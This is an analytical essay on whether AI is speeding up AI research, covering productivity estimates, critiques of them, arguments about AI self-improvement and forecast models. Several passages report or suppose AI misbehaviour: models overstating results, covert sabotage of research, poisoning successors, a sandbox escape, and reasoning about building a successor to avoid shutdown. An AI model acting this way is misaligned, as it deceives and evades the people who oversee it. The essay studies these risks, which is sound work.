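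*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports three agent days for each human day. Taken literally, this means that OpenAI gets four times as much work done as its researchers could do alone. But OpenAI may not learn four times as much, because agents may spend many of those days on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. The company's researchers still set priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide when to scale up a system.

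The amount of code is a particularly poor measure of research. AI can write ten lines where a person would write five, and when code is easier to produce, people build tools they would previously have done without. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still argues that an eightfold increase in code implies a labour uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. This follows from standard economic models if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful for at least part of the period. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had only recently become about as good. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks.

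Self-reports can also mislead because people may remember a task that AI finished in minutes more easily than the afternoon they spent correcting it. They may also compare their work with imagined work in which they do all the same tasks by hand. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value people created with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may be worth only an hour's work. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR found that the survey was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way they were framed, and that people are generally poor at answering such questions accurately.

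Ryan Greenblatt proposes a stricter definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On this definition, AI provides a fourfold uplift if Anthropic would be equally happy to lose it and instead have all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was providing this much uplift. Under Cotra's assumptions, a true fourfold uplift would have raised the overall pace to 1.5 to 1.7 times its old level. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's central estimate is well above the prediction of at least one informed outsider.

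Even accurate reports from every employee would not measure the whole company's pace, because faster researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

### Tests of independent research

AI performs much worse when it has to do a whole research project. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results show less about their ability to invent one.

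Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, including building and running the experiments, but the work's original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to support a success rate, but the pattern resembles what Epoch AI found.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still rising exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. OpenAI's figures from the same week are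 similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs OpenAI's models.

Anthropic has more favorable results from tasks with a fixed goal. In one recurring test, a model has to make the code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic was using internally by April 2026, achieved a speedup of about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In another project, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But people chose the problem and the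 scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can already replace human researchers. They are weaker evidence against METR's conclusion, since a research group can speed up a great deal if people supply the ideas and AI implements them. They also suggest that human judgement could become the bottleneck. Anthropic reports some progress in its models' judgement. It asked models to propose the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Its best model's proposal beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Only the improvement over time means much, because Anthropic chose these moments because the human had done badly, and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

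### Other explanations for Anthropic's faster pace

In September Naam saw no sign of acceleration, which was a defensible reading of the models then available to the public. Mowshowitz observes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single step up with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. METR's data on newer unreleased models make an unchanged trend much harder to believe. Since the report, Naam has called it irresponsible for Anthropic to redact the strongest evidence. He now relies mainly on OpenAI and Google, where horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmark scores imply. When he compares the two measures for the same models, the gap is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, smaller than when he uses the best benchmark scores. A gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a doubling in AECI growth means a doubling everywhere, though it doesn't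 show that research has failed to speed up.

The most serious criticism is that something other than AI help may have caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that growth in the top public ECI score roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but almost all of the speedup came from OpenAI's models. Growth in Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI help had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace doubled only once. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have gained the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

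This explanation fits the public data well. It would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, whose progress had already sped up. Anthropic's sustained faster pace doesn't refute the explanation, because OpenAI's growth also stayed high after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. METR agrees that factors other than AI were probably important in late 2025, but claims that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement.

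Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways. The data fit quite well with a trend in which scores jumped with Mythos and then rose about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. The jump could have come largely from building a bigger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of Anthropic models. If Anthropic used more computing power than its usual trend would predict, progress could slow again as later models return to that trend.

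METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but it could still have come from a change in how Anthropic used a steadily growing supply, such as moving more of it into reinforcement learning. dprkay also notes that Anthropic's smaller Opus models improved even faster than the Mythos line. The Opus models may have learned from Mythos's outputs, which would let them catch up without faster progress at the frontier. dprkay guesses that the pace has recently reached about twice the old level but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

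Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a similar speedup, because its models are nearly as good. Yet, as in Naam's figures, agent use at OpenAI has risen far more than the number of experiments per researcher, which has almost levelled off. This is some evidence against a general doubling, though the companies may use agents differently.

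The criticisms weaken the case for a precise factor of 2 more than the case that AI is helping. A 30 to 70% increase in pace from AI would fit most of the public evidence, including Anthropic's lower estimates from earlier in the year and dprkay's version of the graph. METR saw far more evidence than its critics and concluded that the effect was larger, so its conclusion deserves considerable weight. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Even a true doubling would not show that the loop can sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that requires each ECI point to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

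### Telling the causes apart

Staff and computing power were already growing before October 2025, so the earlier pace reflects that growth. They can explain an acceleration only if they began to grow faster or Anthropic began to get more from them. dprkay guesses that the number of Anthropic's capability researchers grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. That would contribute a lot to progress, but it would explain a change in pace only if hiring had previously been slower. METR saw the headcount data, and publishing them by year would settle much of this question.

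It would be useful to know how much computing power each model used in each stage of training. If models built with the same amount improve faster than before, the company is finding better methods faster. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning, could help here. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, a month after OpenAI published its own. A faster fall in loss for the same computing power could not come from more reasoning training, which happens later, and would not come from tuning a model to pass coding tests. But loss cannot show whether AI or people found the better methods, and it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining.

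Tuning to benchmarks is easier to detect. If it explains the faster pace, gains should be smaller on tests that developers have not seen and on work without an automatic score. METR's newer tasks and the companies' data on real use allow this check, and both suggest that benchmarks overstate progress somewhat. But this could explain the acceleration only if the overstatement has grown since October 2025.

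To separate AI's contribution from human effort, we need evidence about who made each discovery. Public competitions can provide some of this evidence on a small scale. In April METR classified human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In August Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had increased their rate. These records measure results rather than activity, so they are much better evidence than lines of code. But AI companies keep their most valuable training methods secret, so an acceleration inside a company might not appear in public records. An acceleration in mathematics also need not mean that AI research has sped up.

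A company could run a more direct test by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research projects for a few weeks and comparing the results. This would measure fairly well how much the model helps. However, few companies would want to slow down their staff, and a short trial would miss gains that take months to reach a finished model.

Later data may also help show which explanation is right. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent fast growth in horizons largely to the expansion of reinforcement learning, and expects that growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of computing power. dprkay thinks the share is already so high that it may be impossible to double again. If reasoning training caused Anthropic's acceleration, the company's pace should stop rising and may fall back during 2027. If AI assistance caused it, and better models keep helping more,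 the pace should keep rising even without faster growth in staff or computing power.

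## Would an advanced system choose to speed itself up?

A system that can speed up AI research might not do so. People who raise the objection to trend forecasts usually assume that it would, and several writers have defended this assumption with an argument about goals. Others have used similar reasoning to argue that a capable system would hold back. Both sides are describing systems that pursue their own goals, but companies currently decide how much AI research their systems do.

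### Why almost any goal favors self-improvement

A chess program that aims only to win games would still have a reason to make its own algorithms more efficient, because it would then play better in every later game. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized this point in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An improvement to a system's software or hardware helps it for the rest of its existence, so a system with almost any lasting goal has a reason to make one. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

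Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement for long. If they stopped a system from changing its own code, it could build a second program to do the forbidden computations.

Bostrom later included self-improvement in a wider thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that a few intermediate aims, such as survival, resources and greater intelligence, help with nearly any final goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

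The argument shows that an advanced system has a reason to improve itself, but other reasons could outweigh it. Self-improvement takes time and computing power that the system could use to pursue its goal directly, and it may also change that goal.

### The system's own alignment problem

Omohundro recognized the second danger, that a modification could subtly alter a system's goals, which would make it behave badly by its present goals for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected systems to study themselves carefully before making changes, but he still expected them to go ahead.

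The legal scholar Peter Salib draws a stronger conclusion. People worry about building AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to make its goals match theirs, which is the alignment problem. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system would face the same problem with its own successor. If the successor had different goals and greater abilities, it could compete with the original for resources or destroy it. (Salib says that talk of an AI's fears and wishes can be read as metaphor, since the argument needs only systems that act as if they had them.)

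Copying the original's training objective into the successor would not solve the problem, because training can produce goals that differ from the objective. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, chests always outnumbered keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to collect keys as a goal in itself.

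Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has learned to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers that casting is faster. The successor is better at the training objective but fails at the goal the first system actually learned. The first system can't easily copy that goal into the successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to read.

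Whether this leads to restraint depends on which abilities come first. Salib thinks AIs will probably learn to recognize the risk first, then to improve AI, and then to align the improved system. Recognizing the risk takes less knowledge than advanced machine-learning research, and there are many more ways to build a more capable system than to build one that also keeps the intended goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", until someone solves alignment.

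A system that had solved alignment would lose this reason for restraint. It could give its successor its own goals and accept being replaced, since the successor would pursue them more effectively. The plateau would then be temporary, though Salib thinks it could be very long if alignment is much harder than improving AI. But large numbers of systems able to do AI research could presumably do alignment research too, which might shorten the plateau.

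Building a successor can be the better choice even if a system has no reliable way to pass on its goal. Suppose the system expects to achieve 60% of its goal as it is, while a successor with the same goal would achieve 90% and one with a different goal would achieve nothing. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of passing on the goal is above two-thirds. If the system expects its developer to shut it down soon, so that it would achieve only 10% of its goal by itself, a chance above one in nine is enough. Companies regularly retire old models when better ones arrive, so a system that acted on such calculations might risk little by building a successor.

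### Editing, copying and building a successor

Salib, posting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, argues that a system faces the same danger when it edits itself as when it builds a separate successor, even though editing does not create a rival. If an edit changes the system's goals, the changed system will try to keep the new goals rather than undo the edit. Editing is riskier in one respect, because a system that builds a successor still exists afterward and may be able to correct a mistake.

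Some kinds of improvement put the goals at much less risk than others:

| Method | Risk to the original goals |
|---|---|
| Train a new system | High, because the new system forms its own goals in training |
| Train the existing system further | High, and the original may no longer exist to correct a mistake |
| Run more copies | Lower, but copies may compete if each one's goal refers to itself |
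| Run the same system on faster hardware | Lowest, though a large change in speed could still alter its priorities |

Salib regards faster hardware as a limited form of self-improvement, partly because people would be likely to notice an AI building a chip factory. But more efficient code can also make a system run faster on existing chips, without changing its parameters. The successor problem is therefore less of an obstacle to making an AI workforce larger or faster than to making it more intelligent. Much of the growth in models based on Jones's equation comes from a larger workforce. However, better training methods take effect only when someone trains a model with them, so a system that refused all new training would give up a large part of the feedback loop.

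The economist Joshua Gans made an earlier version of the argument with formal models. According to Salib, those models assume that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialized systems for gaining power, and that it can't solve alignment. Salib's version needs neither assumption, but it requires a system that plans ahead, cares about its present goals and can influence what happens next.

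### Who directs the research now

Current AI systems can speed up AI development without wanting to improve themselves. When a researcher asks a model to write training code, the model contributes to its successor whatever its goals are. A comment on the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* accepts that an AI might be unable to pass on its values, but argues that this would not prevent self-improvement because once AIs are capable of it, "their makers will have them do it".

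The companies have said openly that this is their aim. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out OpenAI's plans in June, and one of the three core goals is to "build an automated AI researcher", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

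This seriously weakens Salib's prediction as a guide to the next few years. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. Later models do much more of the work of building their successors, so being able to explain the risk has evidently not led to general restraint. But his prediction applies only if the systems have a choice, so their obedience so far does not refute it.

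A system's own preferences would matter more if people let it choose research directions, or if it acted against instructions. Salib suggests AIs could slow human progress by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results that lead researchers to dead ends. Chan and colleagues worry instead about a misaligned system that "poisons" the development of its successors, perhaps to pass on its own goals. Covert obstruction would be hard to recognize from outside because the slowdown would look much like research getting harder.

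### How much computing power to spend on improvement

Anyone who can improve an AI system, including the system itself, must decide when to stop improving it and start using it. Suppose a task would take a system 12 months, and three months' work on its software would double its speed. Improving first is worthwhile, because the improvement and the task then take nine months in total. A second doubling that also took three months would only break even, and a third would waste time. If the original task took only four months, even the first doubling would take longer than the time it saved.

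A system with a limited task may have good reason to stop improving itself early. One with an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, has more to gain from each improvement and would continue for longer. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argues that self-improving systems would come to allocate all their resources by a single principle derived from microeconomics. The standard economic rule is to move resources toward more valuable uses until the last unit in each use is worth the same.

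An AI company faces this decision whenever it divides its chips between research and paying customers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. One, formerly at a leading company, suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1,000,000 in salary. At that rate, a company would gain more from using its chips for research than from serving customers, unless customers paid ten times what the computing power cost.

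The rate would not hold for every chip, because additional AI researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work. Companies also need money for the next generation of chips. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or on governments. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these proportions are weak evidence of what researchers in general expect.

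The decision could greatly affect the pace of progress, even if the AI's abilities stay the same. Suppose AI does all the research, a company uses a quarter of its chips to run AI researchers, and λ (the exponent that determines how much extra labour helps) is 0.5. Using all the chips this way would double the speed at which algorithms improve, if experiments did not become a bottleneck. Cutting the share to a sixteenth would halve the original speed.

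### Limits that people might set

People could also decide to slow AI development as a whole. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

These companies compete, so each has a reason not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Salib suggests that the same problem may be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it can trust the others to show it too. Reliable information about rivals could be enough to prevent a race in a stag hunt, but preventing one in a prisoner's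 dilemma also requires penalties or some other way to change the payoffs.

Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for acceleration. According to SmarterX, the company behind a podcast on AI, a doubling of the rate of progress triggers it. A separate test, for models that could fully replace Anthropic's research staff, sets a cost threshold at a factor of five. People disagree about whether Anthropic has already reached the first threshold. That threshold changes a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive only if crossing it leads Anthropic to slow down.

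On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They insist that developers should still continue to build smarter AI. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

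OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, a form of pretraining loss that shows how well a model predicts text. A company could stay within a limit on computing power and still progress quickly by finding better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee as saying that much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage here, because better pretraining algorithms would change a model's perplexity.

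Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that pretraining loss, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

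Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. It covers open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are public. Among models whose base model had the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for the leading private models, a limit would cut their current ECI growth from 14 points a year to about seven. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into the methods the limit did not cover.

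### Choices outside the trend

A trend line reflects the results of past decisions about effort, but it doesn't show whether people will keep making the same ones. Companies could push progress above the line by moving chips from serving customers to research, or below it by agreeing to wait.

A pause at one company may not affect the frontier trend. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox meant to keep it isolated. Epoch AI's trend follows the top score from any developer, so it can still rise during such a pause if a competitor releases a better model. The effect of a longer, industry-wide pause would depend on which work stopped. If companies halted large training runs but let AI systems continue with small experiments, those experiments could yield better methods that later make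 up for some of the lost time.

Restraint may also become more likely as progress speeds up, because faster progress gives people more reason for alarm. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents AI Futures Project forecasts that are conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but it also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If such a pause delayed the predicted systems, that would not show that the forecasters' model of AI research was wrong. Trend-based forecasts depend on the same condition just as much, although they seldom state it.

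## How forecast dates move when AI's contribution is included

Including AI's contribution to research usually moves a forecast date earlier, but can move it later if the remaining research becomes harder more quickly than AI speeds it up. How far the date moves depends mostly on whether the speedup keeps growing as AI improves.

### Kurzweil's dates with feedback

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and a billionfold gain in intelligence by 2045. That gain takes 30 doublings. If they all come after 2029, they have to fit into 16 years, an average of 6.4 months each.

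Now suppose that AI does all the research from 2029 onward. Each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of research, but also multiplies the work required for the next doubling by a fixed number, w. If the first doubling still takes 6.4 months, each later one takes w/2 times as long as the one before. The number of months for all 30 is:

6.4 × [1 + (w/2) + (w/2)² + … + (w/2)²⁹]

| w | Extra work for each doubling, compared with the last | Date of the billionfold gain |
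|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2030 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 2031 |
| 1.9 | 90% | 2037 |
| 2 | 100% | 2045 |
| 2.1 | 110% | 2064 |
| 2.2 | 120% | 2117 |

Kurzweil's date stays at 2045 only if w is exactly 2, which means the returns to research effort, r, equal 1. The growing difficulty of research then cancels its growing speed at every step. Anyone who accepts both of his dates is therefore making a very precise claim about how quickly research gets harder. The date moves by 27 years between w = 1.9 and w = 2.1, and nobody can measure w well enough to tell those values apart.

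Feedback can make the date less than 16 years earlier, because the gain can't come before AI takes over the research, but there is no limit on how much later the date can be.

The early dates depend on the generous assumption that AI with twice the ability does research twice as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling AI's ability might make research only 41% faster (λ = 0.5). With w = 1.5, the billionfold gain would then come in about 2072 instead of 2031.

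Generation time affects these dates less than one might expect. When w is 1, the thirtieth doubling would take about three hundredths of a second, which is absurd. If no doubling can take less than a month, the date moves only from 2030 to 2032 when w is 1, and from 2031 to late 2032 when w is 1.5. Both dates are still more than twelve years earlier than Kurzweil's.

### Six years of remaining progress

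Many current forecasts concern the period before AI takes over research. Suppose a trend line shows six years of progress remaining until a superhuman AI researcher. This is a system that a company would rather keep than its whole human research staff. A trend-year is the amount of progress the line shows in one year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI currently multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Lifland and colleagues derived this figure from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The table applies it to the six trend-years in different ways. The right-hand column assumes that the pace without AI's help immediately halves because hiring and computing power grow more slowly.

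| Multiple due to AI | Years needed | Years needed if the underlying pace halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 6 | 12 |
| 1.7 throughout | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 1.7 at first, doubling with every two trend-years | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, but never above 3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

If the multiple starts at 1.7 and doubles with every two trend-years of progress, the first two trend-years take about ten months, the next two take five, and the last two take two and a half. By the end, progress runs at almost 14 times the trend. A constant multiple of 1.7 would save about two and a half of the original six years, and the doubling saves about two more.

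Limiting the speedup to three times the old pace adds only about eight months, because developers reach that limit when the remaining progress would still take more than four years at the old pace, and then cover it three times as fast. Even with this limit, the trend forecast would be almost four years too late.

The halved pace has a larger effect than the ceiling. With a constant multiple of 1.7, the date falls more than a year later than the original forecast, even though AI is helping a great deal. A forecaster who adds AI's contribution but ignores a slowdown in the other inputs could move the date earlier when it should be later.

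### Counting AI's help once

The multiple of 1.7 compares today's pace with the pace before AI contributed much. Applying it to a trend line that already includes the faster pace counts the speedup twice.

Suppose capability used to rise by 10 points a year, AI has raised this to 17, and a superhuman AI researcher is 60 points away. Reaching that level would take six years at the old pace and 3.5 years at the present one. A forecaster who fits a line to the latest data gets 3.5 years, which already includes AI's contribution. Dividing this by 1.7 to account for the AI speedup gives 2.1 years, but counts that speedup twice.

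Real trend lines usually mix data from before and after the speedup. If half of the fitted period came before it and half after, the line rises by 13.5 points a year, so the correct adjustment for today's pace is 17/13.5, or about 1.26. Epoch AI's line for the top ECI score mixes the periods this way. It starts in September 2024, and almost half of its data come from after October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up.

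A forecaster can avoid the error either by starting from the pace without AI's help and applying the whole multiple, or by starting from the current pace and applying only the expected *change* in the multiple. For example, if the multiple rises from 1.7 to 3.4, the current pace will double.

The first method requires estimating how fast Anthropic or OpenAI would now progress without AI, which nobody can observe any longer. The second avoids this, but it fits a line to only a few recent data points, so the line may reflect one unusually good model.

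### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, compares forecasts with and without the feedback. The model follows "effective compute", the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson measures how long AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that automating all of them requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seems plausible.

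If only human investment drives progress, crossing this gap takes about 12 years in the best-guess scenario. When AI also speeds up research on software and chips, and raises the economic output that pays for them, the crossing takes about five. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median crossing time was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

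Much of the speedup comes well before full automation. If AI does half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Output can rise further when companies run many more AI workers than they had human ones, though the tasks people still do limit the gain. Davidson estimates a total gain of two to eight times.

Help from weaker AI systems also brings forward the date at which AI can do all cognitive work. Davidson's median is 2043, ten years earlier than the median in Bio Anchors, an older forecast that uses the same estimates of how much computing power the training requires. Davidson attributes a shift of about six years to this feedback and about two to faster growth in spending on training runs, while some other changes in the model push the date later.

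The assumed difficulty of the goal affects the forecast date even more. When Davidson reduces the median training requirement by a factor of 100,000, the median date moves from 2043 to 2034. Two forecasters who agree about the feedback could therefore still differ by nearly a decade.

The model also implies that a wider gap between partial and full automation makes the transition longer but brings full automation sooner, provided the requirement for full automation stays fixed. This is because useful but limited AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research.

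Some of the 2023 assumptions now look cautious. Davidson assumed that algorithms for training human-level AI would take 2.5 years to double in efficiency and noted that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years. Two years later, Davidson and a co-author put the doubling time at about six months. However, the model has no delay between developing an AI system and using it, which makes the feedback too fast. Davidson allows for this in personal estimates by making the transition about 30% longer, but also gives more probability to a sudden jump.

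### AI 2027 and its curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. When the forecasters published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later because they gave considerable probability to much slower progress. Readers often took 2027 as the forecast.

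Two kinds of acceleration contribute to the early date. One is the feedback from AI research, which makes the last stage of the scenario so short. The other is faster-than-exponential growth in METR's time horizons, even without any help from AI. The forecasters gave this growth pattern substantial weight when predicting when AI could automate coding.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, attacked the timeline model, and this curve in particular. A hypothetical example shows why the curve matters so much. Suppose the time horizon is now one hour, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months, so the curve predicts automated coding within 40 months however long a horizon the job requires. On an ordinary exponential, making the requirement a thousand times longer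 adds 40 months to the forecast. On the accelerating curve, if the original requirement was one working year, it adds only about eight.

The forecast therefore depends more on the choice of curve than on evidence about what AI must be able to do. METR's comparison of curves favored the exponential. Adding AI's contribution to a curve that bends upward also risks counting it twice, because AI's help with research could be what makes time horizons bend upward.

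Lifland released an updated model while titotal was finishing the critique, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, agrees that the curve lacked a good justification but defends the use of imperfect models. This defense is reasonable when no better forecast exists, as long as people who rely on the date know which assumption produced it.

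The scenario's predictions for 2025 offer a more direct test. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic moves the period to about August 2027 to late 2028.

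Even this adjusted date was not their forecast, because they expected computing power for training and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress before counting any help from AI. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues thought, based on METR's findings, that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution can be ahead of schedule even when benchmark results are behind, and averaging the two would hide the difference.

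### How much progress fits into a year

Another model starts from the day a company has AI that can do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, suppose that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each as capable as the researcher but thinking 30 times as fast. The model holds the company's computing power fixed from then on, so any further progress must come from better software. It doesn't predict when full automation will arrive, so it can change only the part of a forecast after that point.

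The results depend mainly on three quantities:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for better software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of recent progress and computing power the other half. With no growth in computing power, software progress would therefore have to double in speed just to keep AI on its old trend. At the low end of their range of speedups, full automation would do only that. At the median speedup of 8, overall progress would be four times as fast as before.

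They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress at the recent pace would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years' worth would. A milestone that a trend line puts three years after full automation would therefore more likely than not arrive within one year of it.

The estimate of the initial speedup comes partly from surveys in which five AI researchers answered questions about this exact scenario. When asked for the total effect on AI progress, they gave answers ranging from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When asked about separate sources of speedup, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, they gave answers with a mean of 14. Because the answers depended so much on how the question was asked, and only five people responded, the surveys mainly show how uncertain informed researchers are.

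AI 2027's forecasters asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power. They said about 40%, which implies, with some further assumptions, that full automation would make software progress 21 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 times, lower than almost all of their numerical estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easier improvements.

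Their value for r involves even more judgement. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to 4, because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run and because developers also improve models after the main training run. They then lower it to 1.2, because computing power would stop growing and research would get harder. Each adjustment is sensible, but the increase and the decrease are both much larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold of 1.

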